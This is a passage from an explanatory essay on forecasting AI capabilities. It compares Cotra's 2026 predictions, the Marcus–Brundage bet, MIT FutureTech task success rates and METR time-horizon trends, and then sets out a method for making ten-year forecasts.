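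A second objection was clearly right. The question asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose a member is certain that 60% of the panel will choose moderate progress and 40% will choose rapid progress. She answers 40% for rapid, although she sees no chance that it will be the most popular choice. The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The institute still uses the scenarios, and in the ninth round, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), members estimated several risks separately for slow and rapid progress.

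### Ten predictions for 2026

Predictions about the next year are easier to check, and they leave less time for surprises. In January 2026, Cotra published ten such predictions on Planned Obsolescence. For each of five kinds of work, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She scored the predictions in mid-August.

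| Kind of work | About 80% likely | Position in August | About 20% likely | Position in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Reached | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not reached |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not reached |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film of festival quality | Not reached |
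| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably reached | Make an excellent ten-hour game | Not reached |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Reached | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Reached in spirit |

Her percentages implied that AI would do about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. By August it had arguably done four. Counting only those four as done, her Brier score was 0.22. It would improve to 0.10 if AI also managed the party and the short film by December and nothing else changed. A forecaster whose 80% and 20% estimates are exactly right scores 0.16 on average, so her final score could be good.

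Cotra's biggest surprise was again mathematics. She had given the journal paper only a 20% chance, but within seven months AI agents were settling open questions, and proof-checking programs were confirming the results. Several people replied that the agents still couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper alone. Cotra agreed that this made the verdict ambiguous, but she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics when she made the forecast.

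The practical tasks were harder to judge. Cotra thought AI had every ability needed to plan a birthday party, but she found no documented case of it doing so, perhaps because setting up an agent for one party takes more trouble than it saves. The two AI models she used to help with the scoring gave conflicting answers on this task. She was confident that nobody had handed the planning of a wedding over to an AI, since that requires dependable judgement over months of dealing with caterers, photographers and guests.

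Across all ten, Cotra estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She warned that tasks which are easy to specify are also easier for AI, so progress on her list probably overstates progress elsewhere. Her January forecast for METR's time horizon, the length of software task that the best AI completes half the time, also looked too low by early March. She had expected it to grow from just under 5 hours to 24 hours by the end of 2026.

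Forecasters have also overestimated AI. Cotra's predictions for 2025 were too high on almost every benchmark, though she expected the leading companies' revenue to be about $17 billion a year and it was $30.5 billion. The blogger jessicata, who collects public predictions about AI every year, found that most of those about 2025 overestimated its abilities. One was that a model from OpenAI's o-series had a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. People who publish bold short-term predictions tend to expect a lot of AI, so the collection is not a fair sample of experts. Large surveys have a different weakness, which is that many respondents have spent little time thinking about the question.

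### The Marcus–Brundage bet

In December 2024, Gary Marcus, a scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, made a public bet, described in their article *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At these odds, Brundage needs at least a 10/11 chance of winning (about 91%) for the bet to be fair to him.

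The tasks exclude physical work. AI must be able to:

- follow a new film and answer questions about it
- do the same with a new novel
- write accurate short biographies and obituaries
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- write Pulitzer-quality books
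- write Oscar-quality screenplays
- make Nobel-quality scientific discoveries
- translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check

The terms are unusually clear about the difference between one system and many. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but developers may spend a modest amount of money and time tailoring a system to each task. Marcus and Brundage suggest about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task, or $10 million and 100 weeks for the whole list. A task also counts if AI could do it within those limits but nobody has tried. The judges can therefore credit AI with a task that nobody attempted because it was unprofitable, though they may have to guess whether AI would have succeeded.

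In early 2025, Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. He was right. Blogger jessicata judged that AI could perhaps answer questions about new novels by then, but could not do four of the tasks. One reader thought Claude Opus 4.5 could probably also do the task of writing 10,000 lines of code.

There is no official score yet because the judges will rule only after the deadline. AI has moved closer on several tasks in 2026. Agents can now produce new proofs that a computer can check, which suggests that translating published proofs into that form is within reach. But the bet requires success on all 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. In games, Claude Fable 5 finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June after about 50 hours of play, which shows that it can persist at a long game but not that it can master almost any game within hours.

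Three of the ten tasks require a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. Even if AI can do the other seven by the end of 2027, Brundage needs one of these three to win. The discovery is probably the most likely, since AI is advancing fastest in mathematics. The judges might then have to decide whether a proof of a famous theorem counts as a scientific discovery, and whether the AI produced it with little enough human help.

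## How can one estimate what AI will be able to do in ten years?

Researchers surveyed in 2016 were roughly right about how many tasks AI would master, but wrong about the order. A forecaster can also test AI on a sample of tasks, measure how fast the results improve, and extend the trend. This works fairly well for desk work that AI already does some of the time, but not for tasks at which AI nearly always fails, because there is no trend to extend.

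### The broadest measured trend

The best data for this purpose come from Mertens and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group. They used GPT-4 to screen 18,786 O*NET tasks for time savings, which left 11,768, and then used GPT-5 to turn these into assignments of about 150 words that contained all the necessary information. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks. Five of the 41 models answered each assignment, and someone with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated all five answers. The researchers didn't tell the raters that AI had written the answers.

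An answer counts as a success if the rater thinks a manager would accept it without edits. The researchers relate the chance of success, p, to the time T that a person would need, here in minutes:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 · log₁₀ T

The fraction on the left is the odds of success, so a 60% chance means odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The slope of −0.27 means that a tenfold increase in task length lowers the logarithm of the odds by only 0.27. The formula gives a 63% chance of success on a one-hour task, 57% on a ten-hour task and 50% on a 100-hour task.

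Success varied more between kinds of work, from 49.8% in legal jobs to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair.

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
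| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Computing and mathematics | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | 0.07 (not significant) |

Repair work probably comes first because the assignments require only text. A model can write acceptable instructions for fixing a boiler without being able to fix one.

The models came out between June 2023 and August 2025, so the researchers could also measure progress. The best models of mid-2024 succeeded on 60% of tasks that take a person about an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the figure was just over 70%. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, whereas larger models outperformed smaller ones of the same age mainly on short tasks. The researchers therefore assume that the curve of success rate against task length moves up over time while its slope stays the same.

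On that assumption, they project success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, depending on the length of the task. They project rates of 85% to 96% for work at least as good as an average worker's, and 78% to 91% for work better than an average worker's. They call these estimates an upper bound, because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may both slow.

### Slow and fast descriptions of the same progress

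A rise from 60% to 70% in 15 months is eight percentage points a year, which sounds gradual. But Mertens and colleagues also report that the length of task models can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months, which sounds explosive. The two figures describe the same movement of the curve:

gain in log-odds = ln(0.7/0.3) − ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.85 − 0.41 = 0.44

increase in length = 0.44 / 0.27 = 1.64 powers of ten, or about 43 times

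43 times is 5.4 doublings, and 15 months / 5.4 = 2.8 months per doubling

The small difference from 2.7 comes from rounding. Because the curve is nearly flat, raising it slightly moves the point where it crosses 60% from tasks of an hour and a half to tasks of about 65 hours. If the slope were −1.08, the same ten-point gain would lengthen tasks by a factor of only 2.6, which is one doubling every 11 months.

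Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the success rate because, with an almost flat curve, a tiny improvement would produce a very short doubling time even though AI could do hardly any more work than before.

### METR's steeper curve

The best-known trend in AI forecasting uses task length. METR times skilled people on software tasks, fits a curve to each model's success rate by task length, and takes the length at which the curve crosses 50% as the model's time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reported a horizon of around 50 minutes for the best models of early 2025 and a doubling time of about seven months since 2019.

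In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's results with much longer tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

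Mertens and colleagues also fitted their formula to METR's original data and got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope from their own data. The table shows how this difference affects predictions for a model that succeeds half the time at tasks of a given length.

| Length of another task | Success with METR's slope | Success with MIT's slope |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth as long | 75% | 57% |
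| Equally long | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times as long | 25% | 43% |
| 100 times as long | 10% | 37% |

Mertens and colleagues call the steep pattern "crashing waves" because AI goes quickly from failing to succeeding at tasks of a particular length. They call the flat pattern a "rising tide", which they expect to give workers several years to adapt.

Steady gains in success rates can still produce a rapid increase in the number of tasks AI can do to a given standard. In mid-2024, by the study's estimate, the best models succeeded on 67% of six-minute tasks and 44% of five-day tasks. At the study's rate of progress, the longest tasks reach any given success rate only two or three years after the shortest. If an employer required a 90% success rate, AI would fall short at every task length until about 2028 and meet the standard at nearly every length by about 2031. Individual tasks would reach that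 standard over a wider span of years than these averages suggest. On tasks of about two hours, for example, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Mertens and colleagues rule out two explanations for the large difference in slopes. Dropping METR's shortest tasks changed its slope only to −0.99, and raters would have had to misjudge task lengths by a typical factor of 5.5 to flatten a METR-like curve into the one they found. They lean towards a difference in the kind of task, since METR's tasks usually have a definite right answer, while many of their own can be done acceptably in several ways.

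The format of the MIT assignments may matter too. Models had to answer in at most 700 words, so a "40-hour task" was a short piece of writing about something that takes 40 hours. On real research tasks, the success rate of OpenAI's agents drops from 46% for tasks that take two to four hours to 35% for those that take four to eight. If the longer tasks typically take twice as long, the slope is about −1.5, steeper than METR's. That estimate comes from two groups of tasks at one company, but it suggests that the flat curve may not hold for long projects.

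### How reliable is the time horizon?

METR's individual measurements are very uncertain. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model could do some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks were left that could show where it would fail. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable.

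Changes in method also change the results. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks had measured human times, and the rest had estimated ones. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected older models less.

The growth rate may be more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, although a consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. At 3.6 months per doubling, such an error would change the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. The reanalysis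 couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people on harder tasks, which could also distort the growth rate.

Over ten years, small differences in the growth rate lead to enormous differences in the forecast. If the horizon starts at a 40-hour week, it reaches about 2,900 working years by late 2036 with a doubling time of seven months, and more than 200 million with a doubling time of 3.6 months. No job on the O*NET list takes that long, so a forecaster can't use either number to count the tasks AI will be able to do. Success rates are more useful over this period because they can't exceed 100%.

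### Extending the trend by ten years

The failure rate in the MIT data halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Starting from 30% in the third quarter of 2025, ten more years at that pace would give:

30% × ½^(10/2.2) ≈ 1.3%

30% × ½^(10/2.8) ≈ 2.5%

By this calculation, AI would produce acceptable answers to about 98% of such assignments by 2035. Extending the odds of success instead, as the researchers' formula does, gives about 99%. The researchers also say that success could be nearly perfect by 2035 even at the standard of an average worker, but they warn that projections this far ahead are much less certain. Their trend covers 15 months, and this calculation extends it by eight times that length.

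The pace could change in either direction. Mertens and colleagues think a slowdown is more likely, since developers have already increased computing power by several orders of magnitude and further increases may cost too much. But AI may also speed up its own development. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. The estimate applies to one company and to tasks that are easy to measure, but it means the MIT projection isn't a strict upper bound.

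The next table shows how the pace affects a single assignment and a job that requires 50 such assignments in a row. It assumes that mistakes are independent and that one uncorrected mistake ruins the job.

| Pace of progress | Failure rate after ten years | Chance of completing all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the recent pace | 6–9% | 1–4% |
| The recent pace | 1.3–2.5% | 28–52% |
| Twice the recent pace | 0.05–0.2% | 90–97% |

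An AI that succeeds at 98% of short assignments could still fail at most long jobs. This assumes that mistakes go uncorrected, which is harsh, since an agent may notice its own mistakes and a colleague may catch others. Even so, whether AI progresses at half or twice the recent pace makes little difference to the forecast for short assignments but a large difference to the forecast for whole jobs.

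### What the sample leaves out

The 98% applies only to tasks that passed GPT-4's screening, which removed 37% of the O*NET list. If AI succeeded at 98% of the tasks that passed and none of the others, its average over the whole list would be 61%. Even that is generous, because many of the tasks that passed are only partly text. For a repairer's job, for example, the researchers tested the written part but not the repair itself.

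Progress on the missing work may also be slower. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared horizons across several kinds of task. For software, mathematics and science questions, the horizon was doubling every two to six months. For using a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. At four months per doubling, that gap is about two years. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system doubled only about 0.6 times a year. At that rate it would grow 64-fold in ten years, while a horizon that doubles every four months would grow about a billion-fold. This difference is a reason not to apply a trend from text to robots, although one driving system can't represent all physical work.

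The raters saw only answers by AI, so the study doesn't show how often they would have accepted a professional's work. If raters disagree about what is acceptable, they might reject 5% of professionals' good answers too. The success rate for AI would then level off near 95%, and a forecaster who expected 98% would mistake the raters' disagreements for a weakness of AI.

### Reasoning from brains and computing power

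For tasks that AI can't do at all, some forecasters ignore present abilities and ask what it would take to build a system that could do them. Erdil (2025) argues for this method in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI. He grants that extrapolation is often better for predicting progress on tasks that AI already does with some competence. But he thinks a forecaster who only extrapolates will badly underestimate AI, because most of its future value lies in tasks it can't yet do.

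His evidence is that earlier forecasters kept imagining a better version of the AI they knew. In 2013, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne wrote that computers depend on a programmer who can write rules for every contingency, and machine learning soon removed that limit. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. The table left out answering questions, generating images, programming and mathematics, all of which became prominent AI abilities within a decade.

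Erdil finds the same mistake in an influential estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who predicted that AI would raise US output by only about 0.7% in ten years. Acemoglu multiplied the 20% of tasks that language models could affect by the 23% of those that would be worth automating, which gave 4.6% of all tasks. That figure might be right for slightly better language models, but it ignores abilities that appear during the decade. The MIT study has a similar limitation for a ten-year forecast, because it selected tasks using GPT-4's ratings of what language models could help with.

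Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which shows that a physical system can do any mental task people do. He estimates the resources it uses:

- The brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
- A person has lived for about 10⁹ seconds by the age of 30, so learning takes about 10²⁴ operations. The largest AI models passed that amount around 2023.
- The genome limits the brain's learning method to less than 100 megabytes, and evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations to find it.
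- The brain needs only the data that one person sees in a lifetime.

For most tasks, developers already have the computing power and the data, so what they lack is a learning method as good as the brain's. Erdil assumes that the computing needed to find one is equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between what developers have already spent, which he puts at 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ operations, and evolution's 10⁴⁵. There are 15 to 19 such factors. If total spending grows a thousandfold by 2030, it covers three of them:

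3/19 ≈ 16%, and 3/15 = 20%

He halves the 20% to allow for mistakes in the model, which gives a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He then argues that the true chance is considerably higher, because developers can make up for a worse learning method by using more computing power. If spending grew another thousandfold by about 2036, the same calculation would give a 32% to 40% chance, or 16% to 20% after halving.

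These percentages depend heavily on the assumed range and on treating each factor of ten within it as equally likely, which nobody knows to be true. A forecaster could get very different percentages by choosing another upper limit. For example, if human researchers search far more efficiently than evolution and the limit is 10³⁵ instead of 10⁴⁵, the chance by 2030 rises to between 33% and 60% before halving.

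The method also estimates only the chance of discovering a learning method that matches the brain. It is little help in estimating how many tasks AI could do without that discovery, which could still be 70% of the O*NET list. A system as capable as a brain would also need a body for physical work, with hands that are cheap, strong and sensitive enough.

Erdil's approach is more helpful for predicting the order in which AI masters tasks. He expects AI to reach human level first where it has plenty of data and evolution hasn't given people especially efficient methods, so he expects it to do so in science and mathematics before seeing and handling objects. This would have predicted the order of the Putnam contest and laundry folding better than the researchers surveyed in 2016 did. But he published the essay when AI was already advancing quickly in mathematics, so this success is partly hindsight.

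### Are open-ended tasks falling behind?

Another objection to extrapolation is that AI is improving faster at some kinds of work than at others. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued that a gap is growing between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where a program or an agreed answer can show whether the work is right, and its performance on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but if they are right about the gap, a trend measured on software can't predict progress in management or research strategy.

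METR's November update gives their argument some support. It included tasks that require judgement, such as designing a new test of AI. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

That shows there is a gap, but not that it is growing. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. AI is therefore improving at this task, but METR has too few tasks of this kind to say how fast. The bar was also presumably below what would be useful in practice, since METR didn't want to use any of the results.

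METR's main set of tasks also differs from ordinary work in that the tasks involve no cooperation or competition with others and few of them punish mistakes, as Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, which goes too far because software is a large field with many self-contained tasks. But METR has also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

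In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Naam uses internal data from Google and OpenAI to estimate the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. He gets about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's trend are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference is expected, because METR times people who don't know the project, and an employee who does might be up to ten times faster.

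Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly between June and October. But in other OpenAI figures, the odds that the company's agents complete a two-to-four-hour task nearly tripled between March and October. Changes in which tasks researchers give the agents could distort either comparison.

The MIT data allow a broader comparison, because workers rated answers to tasks that often have no single right answer. The odds of success on those tasks rose by about 40% a year. With METR's slope of −1.08 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the odds of success on a software task of fixed length triple every year. If AI now succeeds half the time at one task of each kind, in two years it would succeed 90% of the time at the software task and about 67% at the MIT task.

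The gap would then close again, because the software task has little room left to improve. After ten years at the same rates, AI would succeed at the slower task about 97% of the time. The objection therefore matters most over the next few years, unless progress on open-ended work stalls. It might stall because much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, which requires a way to score the AI's work. Whether it does depends largely on whether AI companies can build graders that identify sound judgement as reliably as tests check code.

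### A procedure for a ten-year forecast

Forecasters should first decide which tasks to include, how to weight them and what counts as passing. For example, they could use the whole O*NET list with equal weights, and count a task as passed if AI does it as well as an average worker in nine attempts out of ten. They must also decide whether one system has to do every task, and whether to count a task that a top laboratory could add within a year.

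The test tasks should be a random sample from that list, including physical work and tasks that AI already does easily, so that selection doesn't exaggerate later progress. Raters should also score work by professionals, without knowing who did it, so that forecasters can see what a good human score is.

Running old and new models on the same sample of tasks, as Mertens and colleagues did, gives a trend without years of waiting. It also removes much of the noise that would come from drawing a new sample each year. With separate samples of 160 tasks, a rise from 25% to 32% would be within the margin of error.

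Next, forecasters should divide the sample by how well the work can be scored and extend each part separately. If the odds of passing grow by a factor g each year, then:

odds in n years = odds now × gⁿ

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Part of the list | Share of tasks | Passed now | Yearly growth in odds | Passed in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk work with an automatic score | 20% | 60% | 3 times | Nearly 100% |
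| Desk work that needs judgement | 40% | 25% | 1.4 times | 91% |
| Physical and in-person work | 40% | 2% | 1.2 times | 11% |
| Whole list | 100% | 23% | | 61% |

A forecast based only on the whole list would be much too high. The share passed would rise from 23% to 30% in the first year, which multiplies the odds by 1.45. If the odds kept growing at that rate for ten years, the share would reach 93% instead of 61%. But most of the early growth comes from easily scored desk work, which can soon add no more, while physical work improves slowly throughout.

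The formula fails for any part of the list where AI passes no tasks, because odds of zero multiplied by any growth factor are still zero. For those parts, forecasters have to fall back on arguments like Erdil's about data and difficulty, or on slower trends in similar work such as driving. They should use a wide range, since a new method could enable AI to do a whole group of tasks within a few years.

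Finally, forecasters should use past errors to set the width of their range. METR's estimate of the doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6 in less than two years, partly because progress sped up. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports a January 2026 forecast of METR's horizon at the end of that year, with the middle 60% between about 15 and 40 hours. By November the horizon was around a working week, at the top of that range, although METR had changed its tasks by then. Since an expert's forecast came this close to missing within a year, a ten-year forecast should at least allow for half and twice the measured pace.

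In the invented example, that gives a range of 48% to 77% for the whole list. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from judgement and physical work, because AI passes almost all the easily scored desk work even at half the pace. Dates for individual tasks need a much wider range than the total, as the errors in the 2016 survey show.
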